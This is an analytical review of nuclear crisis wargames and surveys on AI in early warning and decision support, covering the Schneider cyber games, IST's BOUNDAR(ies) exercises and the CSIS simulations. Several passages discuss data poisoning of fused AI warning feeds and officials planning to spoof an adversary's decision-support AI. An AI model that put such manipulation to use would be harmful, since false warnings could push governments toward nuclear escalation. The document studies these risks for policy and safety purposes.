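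In the second scenario, 79 of the 97 groups went on alert. If "almost 90%" means 44 of the 50 groups with an exploit, then 35 of the 47 others went on alert, or about 74%. The gap of about 13 points is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. Groups with an exploit went on alert more often in both scenarios, which makes a modest effect plausible, but the scenarios aren't independent tests because they involved mostly the same people.

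The result for nuclear use is stronger. The article's percentages imply five uses among the exploit-only groups, three among the groups with both and none elsewhere. If the exploit made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The supplement lists nine uses, not eight, and doesn't show which version the ninth group played. Even if that group had no exploit, which would contradict the article, the probability would rise only to about 3%. The numbers are still small, and three of the nine uses came from one session at Stanford.

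So the evidence that a cyber weapon led some groups to use nuclear weapons is stronger than the evidence that it led them to go on alert. This may be because alert was so common in the second scenario that the exploit could not increase it much.

### Confidence from holding an exploit

Schneider and colleagues explain the pattern mainly by overconfidence. In their account, a group that believes it can switch off the enemy's nuclear forces becomes willing to launch a counterforce attack, which aims to destroy or disable nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. Since the attack might fail or provoke retaliation, the group also puts its own nuclear forces on alert.

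The written plans support this account. In the second scenario, 43 groups described a counterforce strategy. Twenty relied on the cyber attack alone, 19 combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces, and only four planned counterforce without it. One exploit-only group wanted to attack Other State's nuclear command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then force it to surrender. Another planned to alert its own nuclear forces first, to make them less exposed to a surprise attack, and then trigger the exploit to apply pressure. In the surveys, the most common reason players gave for using the exploit was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack.

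Players also treated the two intelligence sheets differently, although the wording was nearly the same. They tended to trust their own weapon and play down the enemy's. Many groups with a vulnerability planned to repair it, even though they had been told that nobody knew how.

Some of this may not have been overconfidence. The organisers had told players that the exploit would probably work, and players who believed them were not making a mistake. The exploit sheet also presented the group's own access as a fact, while the vulnerability sheet passed on an intelligence report about what Other State had and how well Other State thought it would work. A careful reader could reasonably give the vulnerability sheet less weight.

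The groups that invented an exploit are better evidence. Nobody had promised them a working weapon, so their confidence must have come from beliefs they already held. None of these groups used nuclear weapons, but there were only about 15 of them, so that could easily be chance.

In a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, Schneider said the results had at first baffled her. Uncertainty slowed people down in her games, even though international relations scholars commonly expect it to cause wars. Giving people a cyber weapon, by contrast, made them confident.

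### Doubt from being vulnerable

The players who doubted their own NC3 did not rush to strike first. In the first scenario, groups with only a vulnerability went on alert exactly as often as groups with neither a vulnerability nor an exploit. In the surveys, 60% of players in the vulnerability-only groups said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so in the second scenario. One player had "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real", and another thought the group would not be able to launch at all.

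This restraint was practical, since a leader who suspects that the weapons won't fire has a reason not to order a launch, whatever their moral views. Players also showed strong moral and political reluctance to use nuclear weapons. One reported having been "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use the nuclear arsenal.

Doubt also had a harmful effect. Some groups tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving lower-ranking commanders advance authority to launch (predelegation). One group with both an exploit and a vulnerability ordered these commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyber attack on its NC3, and intended to tell Other State about the order. Others favoured automatic retaliation, or a "dead hand", which would launch even if the leaders could no longer give orders. They hoped this would persuade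 Other State that its cyber attack was pointless.

With such an arrangement, a false alarm or a software fault could start a nuclear war without a decision by the head of state. Schneider and colleagues write that "many teams" turned to predelegation or automation, but don't give a number for each. The response form had no box for either, so the evidence comes from the groups' descriptions of their plans. These show that some players found the idea attractive, but not how common it was or how much more common the vulnerability made it.

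The two mechanisms interacted in the groups that had both an exploit and a vulnerability. In the first scenario, these groups attacked Other State's NC3 about half as often as the exploit-only groups did, and 23% of their players reported that their own vulnerability had held them back from cyber attacks. In the second scenario, this restraint disappeared, and several groups gave their vulnerability as a reason to attack. One group assumed that Other State had already compromised its NC3, and planned a cyber attack on Other State's NC3 to buy time and prevent a nuclear attack. Others wanted to gain an advantage. Fear encouraged cyber attacks here rather than nuclear strikes.

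Schneider and colleagues recommend that states build NC3 networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative links. An attacker would then be less certain of disabling the whole system, and in the game the attacker's certainty was the most harmful factor.

### From a cyber vulnerability to an AI warning

The vulnerability-only groups resemble leaders who have been told that their AI warning system may be unreliable, because both must act in a crisis while doubting a system that nobody can repair in time. The game suggests that leaders with such doubts may hand control to other people or machines, and that they won't necessarily panic. Leaders who distrust their communications might therefore rely more on automatic warning and response just when they are least able to check it.

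But the players' doubts were about whether a launch order would reach their weapons, rather than whether a warning was reliable. Doubt about launch orders is a reason to hold back. If a leader thinks a warning system gives false alarms, the sensible response is to wait for a second source. If the leader thinks it might miss a real attack, they may raise the alert as insurance. The game therefore doesn't show whether doubt about a warning would make leaders more or less likely to raise the alert.

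The players saw no AI output, such as a list of suspected launches or a confidence score, and no fabricated images or news reports. Everything in their briefing was true within the game, including the enemy's nuclear mobilisation, and they had no reason to check it. The game therefore didn't measure automation bias or the ability to spot a forgery.

The confidence mechanism may apply to AI better than the doubt mechanism does. If an AI system appeared to have located all of an enemy's mobile missiles, leaders would have much the same reason as with the exploit to think they could disarm the enemy before it fired. The AI would then increase the risk by seeming to work well. However, no group in the game faced this situation, and an intelligence estimate might not inspire as much confidence as a weapon.

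The share of groups on alert rose from 33% to 81% between the two scenarios, a 48-point rise that is several times larger than any difference between the versions. The invasion must account for some of the rise, since the organisers escalated everything at once. But the players had also just learned that Other State was mobilising its nuclear forces and considering a first strike. If a fabricated report convinced real leaders of the same thing, they might well react in the same way. The game can't confirm this, because a real government would question the report, and its rivals and allies would comment on it too.

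Schneider (2026) has since argued, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, that the most dangerous cyber attacks are those that "exploit trust in data to degrade decision-making". Her argument is based on how networks are built, not on the games, and it seems to conflict with her finding that uncertainty restrains people. The two can both be true if the effect depends on whether the victims know about the problem. The vulnerable groups in the games knew about their weakness from the start, but a leader whose data an enemy has secretly altered does not know this and may feel quite certain. Data poisoning, which players in later exercises on AI in nuclear command themselves raised as a fear, is a hidden attack of this kind.

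In the podcast, Schneider also described how AI changes early warning. During the Cold War, launch detection relied heavily on a few specialised satellites. States now have many more sensors in space, at sea and on land, and machine learning can combine their different data in close to real time. She considers this an improvement because states no longer depend on a handful of satellites. The drawback is that the data are combined in a few processing centres, which an enemy can attack. An error at one of these centres could also make several apparently independent reports wrong at once.

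Schneider's next series of games came closer to this problem. Its archive entry, *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, describes two sets of experimental versions. One varied the structure of the players' early-warning network to test its effect on nuclear stability, and the other varied cyber vulnerabilities in the nuclear forces. Groups of three to five people made two moves, with set rules for what happened in between. The entry gives no results.

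## The IST exercises on AI in nuclear command

Players in the International Crisis Wargame had no AI system to trust or doubt. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank that brings technology companies and officials together, has since built two exercises around such systems. In the first, BOUNDAR(ies), players advised a national leader in a crisis while AI took over more of the work of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In the second, a workshop in April 2025, participants discussed four imagined futures.

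Players in BOUNDAR(ies) trusted human sources more than machines, whereas experiments on automation bias have often found that people rely on machines too much. An official who trusts the software too much may raise the nuclear alert over a false warning, while one who trusts it too little may dismiss a true warning or a correct report that nothing is happening.

### The rounds of BOUNDAR(ies)

In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) describe the exercise as part of a project for the US State Department's arms control bureau. The project's participants included senior people from the State Department, the Pentagon and the White House science office, as well as AI researchers, especially those who work on safety. They spoke under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

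The players acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries. The designers planned four full rounds and two half rounds, each bringing AI closer to the nuclear decision. Wehsener and colleagues sort the players' reactions by theme, so it isn't always clear which round a remark came from.

Round 1 was about whether to adopt AI at all. Players wanted to know how the military had tested each system and how accurate it was, and they worried that nobody had full accuracy statistics. Some wanted to move money from AI research to conventional forces and nuclear delivery systems. Players also suggested treating the AI as a demonstration and signaling to the adversary that it was still under development. This would reassure the adversary only if it believed the signal.

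In round 1.5 the adversary adopted AI too, and the countries tried to outdo each other. Players feared that a rival in a hurry would skip testing, and they saw a dilemma in helping it test. Sharing test methods would make an accident less likely, and a false alarm in a rival's warning system endangers both countries. But sharing them could also reveal secrets and help the rival build better systems.

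Round 2 merged the separate inputs into one stream of data. Players greatly feared data poisoning throughout the exercise, especially when policymakers relied on a single system that fused its sources. With two separate sensors, an attacker has to corrupt both in matching ways, or the sensors will disagree. After fusion, officials may see only one answer and have no easy way to tell which input is wrong. Some players suggested reverting to the last dataset that everyone trusted, but they weren't sure this was technically possible. Even if it is, analysts would hardly have time to do it while a missile was in flight.

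The United States already has a system of this type, called Pathfinder. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes how it combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for NORAD, and presents it as an example of machine learning that improves the data reaching NORAD's early-warning systems. Pathfinder solved a real problem, because NORAD could not see the whole picture while the data sat in separate systems. But separate displays also had an advantage. In June 1980, officers recognised a false alarm partly because two displays did not match.

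In round 3 the fused stream fed an algorithm that supported the leader's decision, and in round 3.5 an adversary attacked that algorithm. Wehsener and colleagues write of a "liar's dividend" for attackers who poison data. The phrase usually refers to the benefit liars get when people who know that evidence can be faked begin to doubt real evidence. In a nuclear crisis, doubts about the data might paralyse leaders or cause them to escalate by mistake, so an attacker might gain just by making officials suspect an attack on their data. Players worried that officials would mistrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

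Round 4 added targeting. Players found CasX, an algorithm for reducing casualties, fairly unproblematic. They disagreed much more about DialY, which analysed the risk of escalation. Some thought DialY would suit a non-nuclear or tactical operation better, or that it should suggest ways to lower the risk. Their unease is understandable, because an escalation estimate depends on what a foreign leader will do. Analysts can't check that in the way they can check most of what goes into a casualty estimate, such as where people live and what a weapon does.

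BOUNDAR(ies) therefore covered AI in warning and decision support much more directly than the CSIS exercises or the International Crisis Wargame, but it covered nuclear alert much less. Its findings describe what players said about the systems and report no decision to raise or lower the readiness of nuclear forces.

### Why players preferred human sources

Wehsener and colleagues report that players tended to discount information from AI decision support, and consider this perhaps the study's most pronounced result. They do not measure how strongly players did so, and recommend further research on this. The finding is an observation about a discussion, since BOUNDAR(ies) was not an experimental wargame.

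Some players explained the gap by saying that decision-makers have learned to estimate how much to doubt human intelligence but have no similar sense of how far to trust an algorithm. Players also noted that a machine, unlike a person, cannot explain its judgements. Several warned, however, that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence.

The AI researchers asked whether the systems in the scenario were realistic, while the policymakers, who could not tell, distrusted whatever was hard to understand. The two groups also used "explainability" differently. Researchers mean technical methods that show how a model reached its output, but policymakers often mean that an expert can tell them why the model reached its conclusion. An expert's fluent explanation could reassure a leader even though nobody had examined the model's reasoning.

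According to Wehsener and colleagues, the AI researchers among the players "knew the right questions to ask", and decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. A president's advisers in a real crisis may have no AI researcher with them, so the distrust in BOUNDAR(ies) may show how officials react when someone beside them points out the AI's weaknesses.

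Another IST exercise, in the Rocky Mountains in July 2025, produced a similar reaction. Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, describes it in a letter to supporters in the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Leaders from AI companies sat opposite former senior officials, and the organisers gave AI tools a growing role in the decisions. The AI leaders expected the officials to use the tools to act decisively. The officials replied that industry had the expertise, and that the tools were untrustworthy and unfamiliar. The letter is one organiser's account of one day and doesn't mention nuclear warning, but it suggests that the distrust had not disappeared two years after the BOUNDAR(ies) report, although the tools had improved a great deal.

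A former senior US official in the BOUNDAR(ies) project said that "stability comes from confidence, uncertainty decreases stability". The International Crisis Wargame suggests otherwise, since doubt about their own nuclear systems often made players more cautious. Confidence in a system helps only if the system is reliable, and Shanahan warns that using AI across nuclear command may create "false confidence" in the information leaders receive.

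### Leaving the systems on

Despite their distrust, players were willing to keep many of the AI systems running during the crisis. They saw this as a chance to test the systems and get better figures on their accuracy and reliability. Some were comfortable testing AI in a crisis but not using it.

Testing the system during a crisis would be hard to separate from using it, because an adviser who has read that an attack is likely can't forget it, even if the screen is labeled "test". A crisis is also a poor test because, if no attack comes, analysts can count the system's false alarms but can't learn how often it would miss a real attack.

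A technical expert in the exercise proposed a more useful distinction, between using an algorithm to raise a hypothesis and using it to confirm one. Suppose the software indicates that an enemy's mobile missiles have left their base. Officials who treat this as a hypothesis ask for a new satellite image or another independent source. But if they already suspect that the missiles have moved and use the software to confirm it, they consider the matter settled once they get a matching result. The technical participants generally found the first use easier to defend.

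Adding a hypothetical AI system to the earlier radar example, with the same odds of an attack, helps show the source of the danger. The AI system detects as many attacks as the radar but gives ten times as many false alarms, on 1 in 100 quiet occasions. These numbers are also illustrative.

| What officials have | Chance that the attack is real |
| --- | --- |
| AI warning alone | about 1% |
| Radar warning alone | about 9% |
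| AI warning, then an independent radar warning | about 91% |
| Radar warning, then an independent AI warning | about 91% |
| Radar warning, then an AI warning that only repeats the radar's data | about 9% |

The order of the two warnings affects what officials do next, although it does not change the arithmetic. Officials who treat the AI warning as an idea to check will look for radar evidence, which may show that nothing is there. If they use AI for confirmation instead, they will stop looking once its output matches the first warning, even though the AI may have used the same radar data and added nothing new.

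Limiting AI to raising hypotheses protects better against a launch than against an alert. Commanders can reverse an alert, so a hypothesis may be enough for them to order one. A government that kept to this limit could still go on alert each time its AI raised a hypothesis.

### The evidence for automation bias

BOUNDAR(ies) players raised the possibility that decision-makers would overestimate the accuracy of AI. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when there is evidence that the algorithm is better.

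Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both errors in a survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents first identified aircraft by themselves, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Those who gave up a correct answer for the algorithm's wrong one relied on it too much, and those who kept a wrong answer despite its correct advice relied on it too little. Unlike BOUNDAR(ies), which recorded what people said about advice, the experiment measured how they used it.

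Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to vary with people's knowledge of it, but not to rise or fall steadily. They based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The results supported them. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it. Those with a little more were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and whether they read that their adviser was highly competent also had an effect.

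This curve could explain how the players in BOUNDAR(ies) responded to AI. Many of the policymakers knew little about AI, and Horowitz and Kahn found aversion at that level of knowledge. If the curve does apply, IST's findings and the research on automation bias describe people at different points on it. Wehsener and colleagues suggest that more familiarity may lead policymakers towards informed use of AI. But if people move along the curve as they learn, those who start with almost no knowledge would become overconfident first, and a short introductory course could do more harm than none. The survey can't show whether people move this way, because it compared different people at one time.

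In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the nine-country survey who were similar in age and education. The cadets were less prone to both kinds of distortion and had better calibrated trust, meaning that their reliance on the algorithm was closer to what it warranted.

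In the first study, in 2023, Horowitz and Kahn argued that they could survey the general public because there was no reason to expect military operators to identify aircraft differently. Three years later, they and Samotin corrected that assumption when they found that future officers did behave differently.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove this training made the difference. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The cadets also took the survey about two years after Horowitz and Kahn reported the public's results, when AI chatbots had become much more common. Of the 529 cadets the course director contacted, 45% completed the survey for a small bonus in a required course, and those who volunteered may have been more interested in AI than the rest. Still,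 the study is some evidence against the idea that military people will inevitably defer to a machine.

The evidence on trust so far looks like this:

| Exercise or study | People | What they did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BOUNDAR(ies), reported 2023 | Officials and AI researchers | Discussed imaginary AI systems in a crisis | More confidence in human sources; gap not measured |
| Nine-country survey, reported 2023 | 9,000 adults | Identified aircraft, received advice and could change their answer | Slight aversion among the least experienced, over-reliance among those with a little experience |
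| West Point survey, May 2025 | 236 cadets and 702 of the public | The same task | Cadets less prone to either error |
| IST exercise, July 2025 | AI company leaders, former officials and civil society leaders | Faced AI tools in a growing crisis | Officials called the tools untrustworthy |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveyed 111 national security professionals about the implications of advanced AI for their field. Opinion surveys like this one can record whether officials say they trust AI, but not whether they would go along with a wrong warning.

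### Distrust under pressure

The BOUNDAR(ies) players' distrust of AI in a seminar is weak evidence that operators would distrust it in a crisis. The players were introduced to new systems with no track record and had time to discuss them. An operator in a warning centre may have used the same software for years and have only minutes to decide. Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier research links time pressure to greater automation bias.

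Automation bias can get worse when software has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If software is nearly always right, checking it seems like wasted effort. This is a problem for early warning, where better software is meant to make errors rare.

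Kahn and colleagues divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice from a machine, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. An early-warning crew would make the first kind of error by raising the alarm over a false attack, and the second by ignoring other signs of a real attack because the system showed no warning. The BOUNDAR(ies) players talked mainly about bad output and corrupted data, and much less about a system that fails to give an alert.

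Real accidents show that military crews can trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice had favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. People under pressure may therefore hold on to what they already believe instead of accepting a system's output, and in a nuclear crisis that belief could be that an attack is coming.

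Armed forces also adopt software that individual officials might distrust. In the war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to finding targets, to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues say this partly explains why the United States could attack thousands of targets so quickly. These were conventional strikes, and heavy use doesn't prove that commanders trusted Maven too much. But once a command organises its work around such speed, an officer who checks every output slows down everyone else.

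The people in charge of nuclear systems have so far been more hesitant. After the April 2025 workshop, Reiner said that NC3 operators were not inclined to build in powerful new tools because they distrusted them and doubted the quality of the data. He expected AI to "seep into" warning and intelligence fusion anyway, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025). If he is right, the operators' distrust may only delay the use of AI in early warning.

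Distrust of AI also protects people only when they know they are looking at its output. By the time a warning reaches a leader, an officer may have put it into their own words. Wehsener and colleagues' list of measures for building confidence between states includes a norm that humans should brief some AI output. An officer who understands the system could add necessary caveats. But if leaders trust people more than machines, as the players did, they might trust the same output more when an officer presents it. The American analyst who relied on a chatbot in the spring of 2026 passed its error on to others in roughly this way. Neither IST's exercise nor the two surveys tested what happens when a person delivers a machine's conclusion.

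Finally, the rules may require an alert even if the operator doubts the warning, as Strategic Air Command's did in June 1980. Predicting an alert requires knowing what the procedures demand as well as how far people trust the software, but the experiments on automation bias measured only trust.

### Four future worlds

IST held the second exercise in Washington on 10 April 2025. The participants were about 60 people, including serving officers, former officials and staff from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave opening remarks.

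The participants looked at strategic warning, decision support and "adaptive targeting", which means updating targets as new intelligence arrives. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025), Sylvia Mishra, one of the organisers, explains that IST chose these areas because it expected AI use and risk to be greatest there. Strategic warning here includes detecting unusual military activity, such as a change in an opponent's nuclear posture, as well as launches. Mishra warns that if AI misread such signs, a state might have an incentive to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack that had not happened or to prevent one that was not coming.

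Mishra and Reiner's briefing paper for participants limited the discussion to narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and left out artificial general intelligence. This limit was not entirely clear, because the paper also said that AI had moved beyond narrow systems to more flexible tools that can plan and carry out complex work, and that groups of such tools would probably become much more capable within five years.

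IST published the scenarios and questions in October 2025 as the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*. The designers varied how much AI the nuclear states had put into NC3 and how strong the international rules were. The table shows what they assumed about warning in each world:

| World | AI in warning and intelligence | International rules | How warning might fail |
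| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Stability Zone | Merges satellite, radar and cyber intelligence, with fewer false alarms | Strong | Officials short of time rely too much on automated cues |
| AI Arms Race | Spreads quickly, without agreed controls | None | Errors and deception build on each other before people can step in |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Stays out of critical functions | Shared restraint that is hard to verify | AI creeps into the filtering of intelligence |
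| Asymmetric Instability | Russia, Pakistan and North Korea use it for early warning; the United States and China are cautious | Ineffective | False alarms and spoofing in the less careful states |

These are the designers' assumptions, not the participants' conclusions. The published exercise doesn't include the groups' answers or a separate finding about strategic warning in any of the four worlds. It is useful for the problems it set, which differ from world to world.

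The AI Stability Zone looks like the safest scenario. In it, near-disasters caused by AI hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, have led most nuclear states to agree on rules and to keep humans involved at every stage. US Strategic Command has already promised something close to this in a 2025 statement, quoted by Mishra and Reiner, which commits the United States to human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The pledge covers the information as well as the launch order, but an officer who accepts every AI warning without checking it would still count as a human in the loop.

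In the AI Arms Race, a single software error could start a chain reaction of alerts. If one country's software misread an exercise and that country raised its alert level, a second country's software would correctly report the change. If the second country then raised its own alert level, that would seem to confirm the first country's misreading.

Human-Controlled Stability removes AI from the most dangerous tasks, but the designers doubted that this restraint would last. A government might keep AI out of its missile-warning centre and still use it to choose which intelligence reports an analyst reads. Officials who distrust AI could then depend on it while believing that they weren't using it.

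In Asymmetric Instability, better training or software at home does little to protect a careful state, because the false alarm may come from another country's warning system. The BOUNDAR(ies) players had worried about this when they discussed whether to help a rival test its AI, but neither they nor the participants in 2025 had an adversary's warning system to inspect.

The groups received two questions about strategic warning, one on how AI affects threat detection and response times and the other on the risks of "false positives or overreliance on AI-generated intelligence". Neither covered what would happen if officials ignored a correct warning, even though distrust of AI had been the most pronounced result of IST's first exercise. Participants were also urged not to "fight the scenario", so they had to accept, for example, that AI reduced false alarms in the first of the four futures.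 This rule is sensible when groups have to get through four futures in a day, but it meant that they could explore the designers' assumptions but not test them.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) concludes from the workshop that stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions, and that no existing framework credibly covers certifying AI in military systems, let alone in NC3. IST also concluded that policymakers, officers and engineers urgently need wargames designed for AI in NC3 to test decision support tools "under duress". Such wargames would add the time pressure that both IST exercises lacked.

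IST has since set up an executive committee and four working groups. Shanahan and Rebecca Hersman, who led the CSIS study of surveillance technology, sit on the committee. By June 2026 the project had held half of its planned meetings, including one in Washington with 83 participants, according to IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026). IST plans to deliver its final recommendations by late 2026.

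## The CSIS simulations of a rival that uses AI

Some players in the IST exercises worried about untested software in another country's warning system, but IST did not measure whether this worry changed their decisions. In early 2023 the CSIS Futures Lab came closer to measuring this effect with a crisis game in which some players knew how far a rival nuclear power had built AI into its national security system and others did not.

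Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Jose Macias, who wrote the lab's report, wanted to test a common fear that AI would make crises more dangerous, perhaps through "flash wars" that machines escalate too fast for people to stop. They objected that the evidence came from literature reviews, imagined scenarios and games that weren't designed as tests. They also thought algorithms might instead make deterrence more stable by reducing uncertainty.

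### Two versions of the same crisis

CSIS held two tabletop exercises with 29 players in total, all with at least ten years of national security experience. The players represented Green State, which has a treaty to defend a small country called Orange State. Green's rival, Purple State, has a maritime dispute with Orange. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability, meaning they can retaliate after a nuclear attack. The organisers invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or the United States.

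The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups in separate rooms, each with a facilitator. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. The informed group knew the extent of Purple's AI, which was roughly equal to Green's. The uninformed group knew that Purple had AI but not how its leaders and forces used it.

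The game therefore varied what players knew about the rival's AI, not how capable it was. Neither group faced a rival with no AI or one with a clear lead. CSIS recommends adding such versions in future. It also writes that "varying levels of AI/ML capabilities" had no observable effect on strategy, but comparing these two groups cannot establish that.

### Three rounds against a scripted opponent

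CSIS had written Purple's moves in advance, without telling the players. Whatever Green did, Purple escalated in the next round.

In the first round each player responded to the dispute by picking three options from a menu of 24. The menu had six options of each type (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), and CSIS graded the options within each type from 1 (mild) to 6 (highly escalatory).

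The second round opened with a Purple attack on an airfield and a naval base in Orange. About 20 of some 40 cruise missiles got through, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four military advisers from Green. Players now recommended a military response and chose which part of Purple's "battle network" it should affect. CSIS divided this network into sensors, communications, data processing, decision-making and weapons, which it called "effectors".

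In the third round, Purple attacked Green directly with conventional weapons. It hit intelligence satellites, major early-warning radars, bomber airfields and ports that supported submarines, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. CSIS reports how forcefully players responded and how they judged the risk, but not whether they put Green's nuclear forces on higher alert, which a government that had just lost early-warning radars would have an obvious reason to consider.

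To measure perceived risk, CSIS asked players how likely their response was to trigger nuclear escalation. They answered on this scale:

1. no risk
2. a limited conventional confrontation
3. conventional strikes on nuclear forces and their support systems
4. a limited nuclear attack
5. a large nuclear attack on nuclear forces
6. a large nuclear attack on civilians

The scale mixes how likely an event is with how bad it would be. A player who thought a conventional reply was almost certain and a nuclear reply had perhaps a 2% chance could reasonably have chosen either 2 or 4.

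### One significant difference

The groups differed significantly in only one of the comparisons that CSIS reports:

| Round | What CSIS compared | Informed group | Uninformed group | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mix of diplomatic, informational, military and economic options | Over 60% of players combined several kinds | Over 60% of players combined several kinds | No |
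| 1 | Strength of the chosen options | 10 choices at level 1; 14 (36%) at level 3 | 4 choices at level 1; 23 (60%) at level 3 | No |
| 2–3 | Part of the battle network to attack | Leaned towards decision-making | Leaned towards weapons | No |
| 2 | Perceived risk | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
| 3 | Perceived risk | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
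| 3 | Military response | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still conventional | Yes |

The two groups' averages were similar in the first round, but CSIS suggests that informed players sent mild signals because they expected Purple's AI to notice them, while uninformed players used mid-range options to probe what Purple could do.

The numbers give this only modest support. The percentages imply about 39 choices in each group, or 13 players, for a total of 26 players rather than 29. If every choice were independent, a gap as large as the one at level 3 would occur by chance roughly 5% of the time. But each player made three choices, so the choices were probably not independent, and a gap could have appeared at any of six levels. A preference for mild signals also does not explain the whole pattern. If the two averages really were close, the informed group must have made more forceful choices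 too, offsetting its extra mild ones.

The significant difference between the groups came in the third round, when both agreed that Green and Purple were at war. The informed players chose limited strikes, hoping to leave Purple a way out, and talked about signalling to Purple's algorithms as well as its leaders. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", using a stronger conventional strike to make up for what they did not know.

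This is a plausible reaction, but the evidence for it is fragile. Six independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck. The result needs a second set of games before anyone relies on it.

The CSIS result also seems to conflict with the International Crisis Wargame, in which Schneider and colleagues found that uncertainty tended to restrain players. But those players doubted their own weapons, while the uninformed players in the CSIS game had no such doubt about Green's forces, so they could respond to a poorly understood opponent by attacking it with more force.

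### How the players reasoned

The groups' discussions differed more than their choices. Players in the informed group talked mostly about Purple's leaders and how to reach them, in public or through third parties. They treated AI as a tool those leaders used. The uninformed group put more effort into diplomacy, partly to find out what Purple's AI did. Its members thought both sides would be safer if each understood the other's systems.

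Both groups wanted more surveillance of the region but saw that it might backfire. The informed players realised that Purple's automated warning system might not be able to tell a show of resolve from preparations for an attack. Some uninformed players feared that Purple would feel obliged to send its own forces in response. They decided that the information was worth the risk. The policy teams in the 2019 CSIS exercises had been more hesitant, but they had voted on particular aircraft and drones, some of which would have flown close to an opponent's borders.

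CSIS argues that a warning algorithm trained on past deployments would probably classify the extra surveillance flights as routine, because such flights are common and wars are rare. This is reasonable for software that estimates the chance of war, but it applies much less to a missile detector, whose score may not account for how rare launches are. Engineers can also make software predict attacks too often by adding many simulated ones to its training data. And a system that nearly always predicts peace would be of little use for warning of a real attack.

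The informed players saw attacking Purple's decision-making layer as a way to slow the crisis and keep Purple from retaliating "at machine speed". CSIS's account of the processing layer is inconsistent. CSIS first says these players preferred to target processing as well as decision-making, then says they wanted to limit attacks on processing because data centres often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications.

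The informed players, who were experienced officials, also discussed ways to "spoof and confuse" the AI that helped Purple's leaders analyse the crisis. They hoped to gain an advantage without causing accidental escalation. They were considering giving a nuclear-armed government false information to calm a crisis. A real government whose software had been confused might do nothing for a while, but it might also conclude that an attack had begun.

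Some uninformed players saw part of this danger and worried that attacking Purple's communications would leave its algorithms with old data and make their bad advice worse. They preferred to strike Purple's weapons, because they could do so quickly and visibly while keeping the attack proportionate.

These conversations may be the game's most useful product. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy magazine, argues that part of the value of a wargame run only once or twice lies in how players reach their decisions.

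### How much the null results rule out

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real, but chance could easily explain it. With 29 players, if about half of each group picked a certain option, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups would run from about −36 to +36 percentage points. Knowledge of a rival's AI could make officials about 33 percentage points more or less likely to choose that option, and a game of this size might well miss the effect.

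The risk ratings are a little more informative. If players' answers typically varied by about one step on the six-point scale, a finding of no difference would still be consistent with a true gap of about three-quarters of a step. It would be hard to reconcile with a gap of two steps, such as one group expecting limited conventional fighting and the other a limited nuclear attack. So the game is reasonable evidence against the strongest claim, that not knowing about a rival's AI is enough to make most experienced officials expect nuclear war.

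A group of 14 provides little evidence about rare choices, which matter most in nuclear crises. If ignorance of the rival's AI led one official in ten to make a disastrous decision, a group that size would include no such official about 23% of the time.

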